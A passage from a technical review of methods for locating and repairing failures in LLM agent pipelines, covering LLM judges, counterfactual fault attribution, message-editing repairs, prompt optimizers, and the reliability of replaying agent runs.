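*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures. Human labelers attributed 56 of them to this intermediate software, while a judge that read the whole transcript attributed 97 to the language model. The judge's agreement with the human labels was close to chance, at most 0.04 on the scale used above. A procedure that checks the path between model and tool scored 0.77.

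Replaying a run solves this problem only if the substitute path bypasses the faulty layer. A replay with one substitute path detected all 20 cases in which the outermost layer had altered the call, but none of the 48 that arose in a deeper layer the substitute still used.

A transcript may not even show whether a run failed. On SILENT-Bench, success depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-over as a failed one. When Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral Small to estimate the probability that each run had failed, the average estimate was slightly higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

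A developer can give the judge more than the transcript without re-running the agent. The system in *Verifying the Verifiers* lets a model run code and tests in a sandbox while it investigates. Its best version reached an agreement of 0.83 with the human annotators, but how much the extra access helped depended on the model.

### Counterfactuals that a model imagines

Several recent methods build a causal graph from the transcript without running anything. The graph shows which steps used the results of which others, and the methods use it to reason about how an error might have spread.

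DeFA first links steps whose relation is clear from the transcript's format, such as a tool request and its result. A model then adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content, marks suspicious steps and traces what followed from them. In one Who&When run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and reported five shared films instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the faulty step by following the chain from 12 to 16 to 19 and comparing the table with the agent's reading of it.

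DeFA chooses between candidate steps by prompting a model to judge whether a correct step at that point was feasible and would have turned the failure into a success. This is the right question, but the answer is the model's prediction of how the agents would have behaved.

*DCFA* uses the do-operator in its formulas. To decide whether step p influenced step q, it prompts a model to judge whether q would still have occurred without p and whether p would have been enough to cause q. Here do(p) is part of a question to a model and does not change any running system.

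Its test of a candidate step i works as follows:

1. A model that knows the correct final answer writes a corrected version of every step.
2. The software joins the corrected steps 1 to i to the original steps from i + 1 onwards.
3. A model simulates the outcome of this combined transcript.
4. The software measures how close the simulated outcome is to the correct answer.

The second step is the weak point. Suppose we correct only the rewrite for order 4417. The combined transcript then contains a request to keep the white lamp, followed by the original plan to cancel the whole order. A real planner would have responded to the better rewrite. If the simulating model treats the recorded plan as fixed, the outcome improves only when we also correct the router's choice of tool, so the method would blame the router. If the model instead generates a new plan, the result depends on how well it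 predicts the planner rather than on the recorded steps. *DCFA* fairly describes the method as "counterfactual-inspired" and its interventions as approximate.

SIRCA works backwards from a complaint, such as a customer writing that the agent cancelled both lamps. If the user did not complain, the software writes a substitute message from what it knows about the failure. A model rates how far each earlier step introduced the error or inherited it, and the software builds a weighted graph leading to the complaint. The model then proposes up to four repairs. For each combination of repairs, the software deletes the affected steps from the graph and calculates a score:

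0.50 × blocking + 0.35 × sufficiency + 0.15 × minimality − penalty

Blocking measures how much of the graph's connection to the complaint disappears. Sufficiency is the model's rating of how well the repairs would solve the problem. Minimality is higher for smaller changes, and the penalty grows with the number of repairs. The final choice also depends on a second score for the steps' responsibility.

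Jiang and colleagues call these deletions "static interventions", but the deletions only change a diagram that a model helped to draw. If the diagram lacks a link, deleting steps will not reveal it. Deletion also can't separate an error's origin from its later stages, because removing the router also cuts the path from the rewriter. That distinction depends on the model's earlier ratings.

Another test of SIRCA used 50 runs from telecommunications work with real user complaints, some of which had several causes. SIRCA found at least one labelled cause in 47% of the runs. Only about 20% of the steps it named were correct, compared with 23% when a model simply read the whole transcript.

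An imagined counterfactual can still be correct, and language models know a lot about how such agents behave. But scores on Who&When are weak evidence that a method's counterfactuals are correct, because the labels also come from people imagining what a correction would have done. A method could match the labels by reading transcripts the way people do, even where both are wrong about what would have happened.

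*AgenTracer* avoids some of this problem by using execution during training. It replayed failed runs with changes and planted errors in successful ones, then trained a small model on the resulting labels. The finished model needs only a transcript. Naagarajan and Streif report that it scores 42.9% on Who&When's automatically generated runs when given the correct answer to the task and 37.3% without it. Both scores clearly beat the positional rules, but its 20.7% on the hand-built runs does not clearly beat them.

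### The case for reading first

Reading a transcript takes far less compute than re-running an agent. Testing every step of a 52-step run, with five continuations and five placebo replays per step, would take 520 partial runs. With Grok 4.6, SIRCA named the labelled faulty step or one next to it in 41% of the hand-built Who&When runs. Testing only the named step and its two neighbours would take 30 partial runs, and a developer could widen the search if none of the three corrections worked.

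For many failures, reading the transcript is also the only option, because nobody can restore the system's earlier state or because the provider has withdrawn the model.

The best evidence that models can diagnose faults by reading a transcript comes from Canale and Soulis's replay experiment. Each of the 13 models saw only a transcript and proposed repairs that clearly beat the placebo. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent, and accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without them.

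Diagnoses do not all have to be right if the developer can test them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis, ask for a separate one for each of the agents' attempts at the task, and test it by intervening.

The shop could also meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's condition for trusting diagnoses made without a re-run, which is a test on representative cases confirmed by intervention. It could ask a model to name the faulty step in failures from a test system, then measure how much more often the run succeeds when that step is corrected than when it gets a placebo change.

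## From a located fault to a working repair

A developer who has found the step or component that caused a failure can repair either that run or the system. When repairing a single run, the developer knows that it failed and often knows the right answer. Repairing the system means changing a prompt, a model, a tool or a connection between components, and the change has to work on new messages.

### Editing a message and letting the agents continue

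DoVer, the method of Ma, Zhang and colleagues, repairs single runs of agent teams in which a coordinating agent plans the work and instructs the others. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the record of the failed run into trials, each consisting of one plan and the steps that carried it out.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit, either to the coordinator's plan or to one of its instructions to another agent.
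4. The software restores the state just before the edited message and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

| Agent team and tasks | Edits tested | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, web tasks (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA, all levels) | 99 | 17.6% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA, easiest level) | 63 | 27.5% |
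| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% |

The experiment has no control in which the agents continue from the same point without the edit. In the placebo comparison by Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 42% of MathChat's failures on GSMPlus disappeared without any correction, but only 2.7% of Magentic-One's failures on GAIA did. The two studies used different failed runs, and DoVer may restart earlier, which would give the agents more chances to avoid the mistake. Even so, the 17.6% and 27.5% on GAIA are probably better evidence of repair than the 49% on school mathematics.

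Ma, Zhang and colleagues also use the continuations to judge each hypothesis, counting it as validated if at least two of the three succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit at least twice, the hypothesis is partly validated if the agents got at least a fifth further through the task, and refuted if they did not. All other cases are inconclusive. For Magentic-One, the edits validated or refuted 29% of the hypotheses on AssistantBench, 37% on the mixed GAIA tasks and 59% on the easiest ones.

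Some refutations are clear. In one run, the model blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. The edit told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. But a correct diagnosis can also be marked as refuted if the run contains a second mistake or the edit is poor.

Some of the inconclusive cases revealed gaps in the agent's tools. In one, the edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. In others, it could not read PDF files. The researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and fixed the PDF handling, and DoVer could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive. Better instructions alone could not have repaired those runs, and the two fixes will also help on later tasks.

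DoVer did much better than methods that start from the end of the run. On 26 failed GAIA runs, having a model criticise and revise the final answer rescued none, and passing the criticism to the agents for another round also rescued none. This shows the value of going back to an earlier point, but not the value of the diagnosis, because the researchers did not test going back to the same point without it.

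### The smallest edit that works

*CausalFlow* searches for a repair at every step of a failed run except the last. A model proposes three replacements for the step, and the step is responsible if any of them leads to success:

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the K = 3 replacements succeeds, and 0 otherwise

If several replacements succeed, the method keeps the one closest to the original text. It measures closeness by comparing the two texts position by position, which can overstate the difference. For example, "Cancel the blue lamp in order 4417" keeps every word of "Cancel order 4417", but only "Cancel" stays in the same position, so the new request counts as an almost complete rewrite.

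The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The table compares it with two methods that rewrite the answer after the model has criticised it:

| Benchmark | *CausalFlow* | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Hard web questions (SealQA Hard) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
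| Medical web research (MedBrowseComp) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Self-Refine repaired almost twice as many Python programs, but it changed more of the text. It is the better choice for someone who only needs a working program. A small edit is more useful for finding out what was wrong. *CausalFlow* proposes using pairs of wrong and corrected steps as training data.

Accepting a repair after one success in three attempts makes false repairs likely. Suppose an agent would recover 20% of the time regardless of the replacement. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the same held at each of five steps, 96% of failed runs would yield at least one false repair. Under DoVer's threshold of two successes in three, each edit would pass by chance only 10% of the time.

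Only the Python programs were actually run. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the changed run would have succeeded, so luck in the later steps matters less and prediction errors matter more. If the predictor wrongly accepted one bad replacement in ten, three attempts would produce a false repair for 27% of steps. Reviewers manually checked 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge. They could not establish that the agent would have continued as predicted.

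Another figure suggests that some repairs were unstable. *CausalFlow* flags a step only if replacing it turns failure into success, so 100% of flagged steps should have such a replacement. The reported share is only 68% to 84%, possibly because some successes did not recur when the researchers checked them again.

The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the model that writes *CausalFlow*'s replacements is given the correct answer and told not to use it directly, while Self-Refine's prompts do not include it. When the answer was withheld, the share of successful replacements fell from 63% to 41% in a test on 21 SealQA runs and from 65% to 59% on medical research. It rose slightly on Python programs, where tests can check the result.

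*CausalFlow* requires the agent to record its work as typed steps. On school mathematics, this lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

### Patching one component's prompt

Yoon and Kim tested whether their diagnosis of the customer service pipeline led to a better system. For each component, they took the five worst errors from the 500 diagnosis tasks and added them to its prompt as corrections, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each correction showed an input, the wrong output and the reference output. They patched one component at a time and ran the pipeline on separate test tasks, using the same five corrections for every task.

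The replacement test had ranked the router first and the rewriter last. Patching them had the opposite effect:

| Agent | Test tasks | Change in F, rewriter patched | Change in F, router patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 111 | −0.191 | +0.243 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | −0.402 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | −0.659 | +0.683 |

F is the failure index, so a negative change is an improvement. It started at about 3.6 for all three agents. Patching the planner or the response generator changed F by less than 0.1 in the two agents tested.

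For gpt-4o-mini, the harm from patching the router was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.036), but the benefit from patching the rewriter was not (p = 0.086). The difference between the two patches was clearer (p = 0.008), with a modest standardised effect size of 0.37. For Qwen3-32b, both the harm and the difference had p < 0.001 before correction. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.177 after correction).

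Because F includes the patched component's own severity, the tool that the agent chose first is a better measure:

| Agent | Correct tool, no patch | Rewriter patched | Router patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 37.8% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.3% | 53.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32b | 44.9% | 44.9% | 24.5% |

Patching the rewriter helped Llama 4 Scout choose correctly in 12 more tasks. It did not change how many tools Qwen3-32b chose correctly, despite the large fall in F. Patching the router reduced gpt-4o-mini's correct choices by five, which would not be significant even if no other choice had improved (p = 0.06). Qwen3-32b's correct choices fell from 22 to 12, which is more convincing evidence of harm, but its patch used gpt-4o-mini's errors rather than its own.

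Other attempts to improve the router had almost no effect on F. It changed by −0.014 when GPT-5 rewrote the router's instructions and stayed about the same when the router ran on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing the router's output with the reference lowered F by 2.007 for gpt-4o-mini and 1.795 for Llama 4 Scout. Much of that fall must come from removing the router's own severity, but the gap between replacing and patching is still large. A replacement test doesn't measure how likely a new prompt is to produce a correct output.

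### Why patching the router did harm

Yoon and Kim propose that later components adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors breaks a "linguistic contract" between them. They estimate how strong this adaptation is from the router's share of compensators, although that share may only measure how much the router's output depends on its input. The share was close to 100% for the two agents that the patch harmed and zero for Llama 4 Scout. With only three agents, there is a one in three chance that the share would match the pattern of harm by luck.

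Adaptation doesn't easily explain several of their own results. The patched router chose the wrong tool more often, and it made that choice before any later component ran. Running the router on Gemini 2.5 Pro should have replaced gpt-4o-mini's usual errors with different ones, yet it did no harm. It's also unclear how the components would have adapted, since nobody trained them together. A developer might have tuned the later prompts to the router's usual outputs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

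Badly chosen examples are a simpler explanation. All five of the router's corrections showed a wrong choice of tool. Such errors were rare in the diagnosis tasks, and most of the differences Yoon and Kim examined in the test tasks were in details such as catalogue numbers. The router may have learned from these five unusual errors to avoid tools that were usually right.

The router may also have lacked information. If neither the customer's message nor the plan contains a catalogue number, a clearer prompt or a stronger model can't supply it. That would explain why rewriting the instructions and upgrading the model made no difference while inserting the reference output did. The remedy would be to look up the order first, which changes the pipeline's structure.

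A developer could test these explanations by giving the router five randomly chosen corrections, or five examples of correct routing. If the harm disappeared, the choice of examples was the cause. To test for adaptation, the developer could feed the patched router's outputs to a response generator with a newly written prompt.

Fixing one component can make a system worse in other settings, even without adaptation. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) studies systems in which one trained model feeds another. Improving the first model can make the second worse, even after engineers retrain the second. For example, the improved features may require a curved boundary between two classes when the second model can only draw a straight one. The second model may also need more training examples to benefit from the improvement.

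### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Researchers had already found a gap between locating and repairing inside single models. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers of a language model to edit when changing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit works best.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how far restoring each layer's activations brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights at nine different layers to give the model a new answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and measured how much that answer's probability rose.

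At the layer that Meng and colleagues' method edits by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason is that the edits worked at almost every layer, which left little for tracing to predict. The average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer left more of the variation in success unexplained, yet tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the total variation. Tracing helped most when the goal was to force the right answer from a prompt with added noise, the situation that causal tracing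 creates.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up in others. A fact may be stored in one layer even though many layers could have stored it. Tracing can then correctly locate the fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

Later work shows that the relationship between tracing and editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues also tested individual facts. A high correlation across layers therefore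 doesn't mean that tracing a particular fact would help a developer edit it.

### Improving a pipeline without locating the fault

A developer can also skip the diagnosis, try many versions of the prompts and keep the ones that score best. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes two early programs that automate this. DSPy treats the pipeline as a program and searches for worked examples to put in its prompts. TextGrad uses another language model to write feedback on each prompt, which guides the next revision. Yoon and Kim group TextGrad with a similar program, Trace, and note that both improve the whole pipeline without distinguishing the component at fault from the best place to intervene.

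Newer optimizers bring back some diagnosis. *GEPA* (2025) has a model read the record of a run and rewrite a component's prompt. It tests the new prompt on a few tasks and, if the score improves, on a larger set. *TextResNet* (2026) sorts the feedback first, so that the model revising one prompt ignores feedback meant for earlier components. *Optimas* (2025) learns a separate score for each component, and this score should rise when the whole pipeline improves. It can then improve a component with fewer full pipeline runs.

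Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested how much these refinements add. A model was given a few randomly chosen task examples and wrote a new prompt, which the software kept if it scored better on a validation set. The method used no diagnosis and no feedback from failed runs. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, it raised average accuracy from 50.2% to 61.1%, the same as GEPA, with 55% fewer runs. Most results come from single experiments, so small differences mean little.

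The averages were equal, but the results differed between tasks. GEPA did better on questions that require several searches (65.0% against 59.0%), and the simple method needed six times as many runs to narrow the gap to 1.3 points. Errors in these tasks can arise at any of several steps, so reading the record may help most there. But GEPA also differs from the simple method in other ways, and Chen didn't test the effect of each difference separately.

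On a task of removing private details from requests, the simple method scored 94.1% and GEPA scored 90.1%. The simple method's prompt for the component that removes the details was 742 characters and stated one general rule. GEPA's was 6,074 characters and included special cases from the runs it used, but these cases didn't carry over to new requests. Yoon and Kim's five router corrections may have had the same weakness.

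A prompt selected for its high score may do much worse on new tasks. On an instruction-following test, the simple method's best prompt was right 96.7% of the time on the validation set but 51.5% on new tasks. With enough candidates and few validation tasks, some prompt will do well by luck, just as some replacement will seem to repair a run if enough are tried.

### Targeted repair compared with optimizers

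*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its method, FlowFixer, repairs pipelines that users build by connecting ready-made components on a screen. A language model first writes conditions that each component should satisfy, such as keeping an itinerary within the traveller's budget. The software then checks the failed run against these conditions. It treats components that broke many of them as likely sources of the fault, especially early components, because their errors can affect everything that follows.

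FlowFixer then chooses one of sixteen types of cause and a matching kind of repair. It can rewrite a prompt or add, remove or reorder components. In one question-answering pipeline that crashed on badly formed input, it added a component to check the input. Its first attempt left the old connection in place, and a check of the pipeline's structure rejected the repair before it ran.

FlowFixer succeeded on 71.3% of 443 failures from three platforms, and GEPA succeeded on 58.8%. A repair counted as a success if the changed pipeline passed on the inputs that had made it fail. FlowFixer could try repeatedly. The test didn't measure whether a repair broke other cases or would help with new ones. GEPA was also at a disadvantage because it only changes prompts, and many of these failures came from settings or connections.

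To repair a pipeline, a developer needs to know which component is faulty and what kind of fault it has. Without its list of causes, FlowFixer still found the right component in 80.2% of cases, compared with 84.4% for the full version. But its repair rate dropped from 71.3% to 53.5%, below GEPA's.

Two other studies count what a change breaks as well as what it fixes. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) estimates which agents and rounds of discussion contributed to a result and uses this to choose which prompts to revise. Its revisions corrected 11% of all answers but turned another 5% from right to wrong. MIPRO, an optimizer in DSPy that makes no such estimate, corrected 7% and turned 7% wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

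*RIPPLE* (2026), which trains coding agents to recover from their mistakes, provides a useful baseline for repairs by testing restarts on an untrained agent. Two restarts turned 6.0% of all tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure, a net gain of 2.4 percentage points. Prompting the agent to reflect on its work periodically gained 1.8 points. Training that rewarded only the final outcome gained 3.7, and RIPPLE's training, which also gives credit to individual steps, gained 6.5. Locating the steps that mattered therefore seems to help, but a method that gains only two points does no better than restarting the agent.

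### Failures with no single fault to mend

Targeted repair assumes that most of the run is worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested this assumption on school mathematics with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and fairly weak model. In 67.1% of the model's wrong solutions, every equation was true, and the error was a misread question or a bad plan carried out correctly.

In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and the owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, and doubled the result. Its arithmetic was correct, but it answered $82 instead of $18.

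Of the solutions that contained a false equation, about half went wrong in the first step. A repair could therefore preserve correct work from before the first false equation in at most 16% of all the wrong solutions. For the others, a repair amounted to a new attempt at a problem the model had just failed.

The 67% of failures may still have had identifiable causes. In the egg problem, a person can identify the multiplication as the mistake, and a replacement test would find it too, but correcting it means replacing the whole plan and changing every later step. A stronger model may fail differently, and Hegde studied single solutions, not pipelines.

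Failures in larger systems can also require several changes. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes agents that build up a library of small programs and revise them after a failure. These repairs changed more than one program 56.9% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 80.8% of the time with Qwen3-Coder-Next, though some of the changes may have been unnecessary. Yoon and Kim's router, *CausalFlow*'s web searches and DoVer's browsing agent point to another kind of failure, in which the agent lacked information or a tool it needed. Editing a step can't fix that unless the edit supplies what was missing.

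Even when a repair is possible, it has to fix more than it breaks. Hegde works out when a second attempt is worthwhile. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. Retrying helps only if the share of flagged answers that are really wrong exceeds

D / (R + D).

In the experiment, retries corrected 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 74.6% of the flagged correct ones, so at least 85.9% of the flags had to be right to avoid a net loss of correct answers. With 87.6% of the detector's flags right, 540 retries produced a net gain of eight correct answers. A perfect detector would have gained about 66 with the same number of retries. Doubling the share of wrong answers that a retry corrects would have had the same effect.

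The same arithmetic applies to a new prompt, except that the prompt affects every case, not just the flagged ones. Suppose the shop's pipeline handles 90% of messages correctly. A new prompt that fixes 30% of the failures gains 3 percentage points. If it also breaks 4% of the cases that worked, it loses 3.6 points, for a net loss of 0.6 points.

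## What the validity of these tests depends on

When a failed run succeeds after a correction, the correction may not be the reason. The developer may have restored the run to a slightly different state, given the next component text it would never normally receive, used a score that doesn't reliably measure success, or run too few continuations.

### Restoring the right state

Replay fidelity is how closely a restored run matches the state and behaviour of the original. Developers often check it by computing a short fingerprint of the saved state, called a hash. Two copies with the same hash almost certainly contain the same data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether such copies also behave the same in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

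Each of 24 saved intermediate states was restored five times, with the random number generator started from the original run's seed. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

A random number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, and the original run had used part of that sequence before the snapshot. The copies all wrongly restarted the sequence, so different tool calls failed in them than in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, every copy matched the original.

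Developers will miss this kind of error if they compare restored copies only with each other. They need to compare them with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the start, a method that produced a match in all 24 cases. Canale and Soulis rebuild states this way, and their software checks that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte before it makes the replacement. Luan and colleagues' SymTrace software stops a replay if the restarted agents send a request that differs from the recorded one. It still works only if someone has reset any outside systems and the agent framework behaves the same way when it receives the same responses.

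The final result can hide poor fidelity. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the script retried failed calls, and the final grade never differed between the original and the copies. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying a different tool, but the experiment didn't test that. In a second environment, restoring the database files at first had no effect because the software kept using an old copy in memory, and it reported no error.

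### What counts as a match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for messaging, music and payments. They executed each run's recorded code again in a fresh copy of the simulation, without calling a model. They did this once with a random seed set at the start of the run and once with the seed reset before every interaction. The number of runs that qualified as faithful depended on both the seed and the criterion:

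| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, which the apps printed with different expiry times. These differences usually did not affect the final database. In four runs the stored data differed, including password reset codes, but the benchmark result stayed the same.

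The right criterion depends on how the reconstruction will be used. A developer who cares only about the final database can ignore differences in printed text, but a live agent reads that text and might respond to it. Even the strictest criterion can miss differences that affect later steps. In one run with 20 logins, both reconstructions passed every check, although one had issued 20 different login tokens and the other had issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out and tried to use the first token again. The token still worked in only one of the reconstructions, so a repair that involved logging out could have worked in one and failed in the other.

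A strict criterion also changes which failures a developer studies. With the seed set once, all 41 runs with at most one login qualified, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 longest runs qualified, and none of the 20 runs that used several apps did. A study limited to the qualifying runs would mostly cover short, simple tasks. Liu and Lu did not test whether this limit would change how well repairs seem to work.

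### Exact and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for replay, exact and distributional. Exact replay reproduces the original continuation step for step when nothing has changed, and a developer needs it to learn what would have happened in a particular run. Distributional replay only has to produce each outcome as often as the original state would. That is enough to estimate an average effect if the developer runs many continuations and compares them with a control.

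By the second standard, the copies with the wrong random numbers could still be acceptable, since each contained a plausible series of tool failures. But five copies with the same series count as only one continuation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of how consistently clinical agents behave, makes the same point about running a model five times with the same seed, which repeats a single draw. A developer who wants an average should give each continuation a different seed.

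Exact replay is difficult with hosted models, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can then produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks and all the text after it.

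Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

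Developers who run their own models can use a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Mahale warns that runs may still not repeat exactly after a change of graphics processor or software version.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls how the program samples tokens but not how the server rounds numbers. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, a local server that handled one request at a time gave the same answer 20 times in each of 12 tests at temperature zero. When it handled other requests simultaneously, the answers varied in 4 of the 12. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated a few requests to a hosted model with the same seed at a temperature of 1, and none of four comparisons gave the same answer. On a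 server they controlled, all 34 calls did.

Lowering the temperature can also change how an agent behaves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that scores varied at least as much between repeated evaluations at temperature zero as at higher temperatures. One model, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded on 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. A developer who lowers the temperature to make replay easier may diagnose an agent that behaves quite differently from the one that failed.

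Two runs that share random numbers may still often pick different tokens. Mahale studied the sampler that goes down a fixed list of tokens. After a moderate change in the probabilities, the best possible way of pairing two runs makes them pick the same token 82% of the time. With the fixed list, they agreed between 0.4% and 63% of the time, and least often with large vocabularies. These figures come from artificial probabilities, not a language model. The best pairing requires the original run's probabilities as well as the new ones, which takes one extra model call per step.

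A developer can measure the remaining variation by replaying runs with nothing changed. Mahale proposes reporting only effects at least as large as this variation.

### Replacements the pipeline would never meet

A reference output can be correct but unlike what the next component normally receives. In two of the three planner cases that Yoon and Kim describe in detail, gpt-4o-mini left its reasoning field empty, while the reference plan from Claude explained the customer's request. A router that usually gets an empty field would then receive extra text. If it chose a better tool, the cause might be the explanation rather than the corrected plan.

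Freezing a later component can create combinations that are just as unusual. In Mahale's simulated pipeline, the tool call usually matches the earlier retrieval. Changing the retrieval but freezing the tool call therefore creates a combination that the agent would produce only about one time in ten. A developer can check how unusual a combination is by running the frozen component on the changed input several times and counting how often it gives the frozen output. Mahale advises reporting this rate separately for cases where the retrieval changed, because the average over all cases is about one half however closely the tool call follows the retrieval.

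When an agent has already acted on the world, a corrected history may contradict the state of the world. Suppose the agent has cancelled all of order 4417, which contained two lamps, and the developer edits its history to show that it cancelled only the blue one. If the agent looks up the order, it finds both lamps cancelled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent reads, given the damage already done. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the developer has to restart before the cancellation, or change the history and the database together.

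The state an agent inherits can greatly affect its performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same code. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

The apparent source of a text matters too. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was moved, word for word, from their own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. A replacement should therefore appear under the same role as the text it replaces, or the test will mix the effect of the words with the effect of their apparent source.

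### Staying within normal operation

Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, address a related problem in cloud services. They don't re-run the failed system. They fit a causal model to records of normal operation and use it to predict what a repair would have done. They call a component the root cause if it meets two conditions:

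- It behaved abnormally while the components feeding it behaved normally.
- The failure would not have occurred if the component had taken a usual value.

The standard way to check the second condition is to infer the random noise in the failed case, then change the component and keep the noise fixed. This can give a badly wrong answer when the failure is unlike anything in the records. In an invented example, the records cover loads of one to three thousand requests, and a service's delay is always about 10 milliseconds per thousand. Then a faulty component sends it ten thousand requests. The service rejects most of them, and the delay is 41 milliseconds.

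The fitted model predicts a delay of 100 milliseconds at that load, so the standard method infers a noise of −59 milliseconds. The method then predicts that a normal load of two thousand requests would have produced a delay of 20 − 59 = −39 milliseconds, which is impossible.

Nagalapatti and colleagues instead draw the noise from normal records, so the model never has to make a prediction for a load that wasn't in its training data. If the noise is usually within 2 milliseconds of zero, the predicted delay is 18 to 22 milliseconds. For a chain of components, they prove that the upper bound on the standard method's error grows with the distance between the failure and normal data. The upper bound on their own method's error depends on how much the noise varies, so the standard method can do better when noise is large.

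If several components are faulty, the method repairs them together, since repairing only one would leave the others sending abnormal values. It then uses Shapley values to avoid blaming components that didn't need repair. It assumes at most one root cause on any path to the failure, so it could miss a planner that made its own mistake after receiving a bad rewrite.

A pipeline developer can run the real components, so they don't need a fitted model. But Nagalapatti and colleagues' method of choosing a repair is still useful, because they draw it from the component's usual outputs for the input it received. For the shop's rewriter, the developer would run it repeatedly on the customer's message and use one of its correct rewrites. If the rewriter never produces a correct one, the developer has to write it, and a successful test then isn't evidence that a small change to the rewriter would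 be enough.

### Stating exactly what changed

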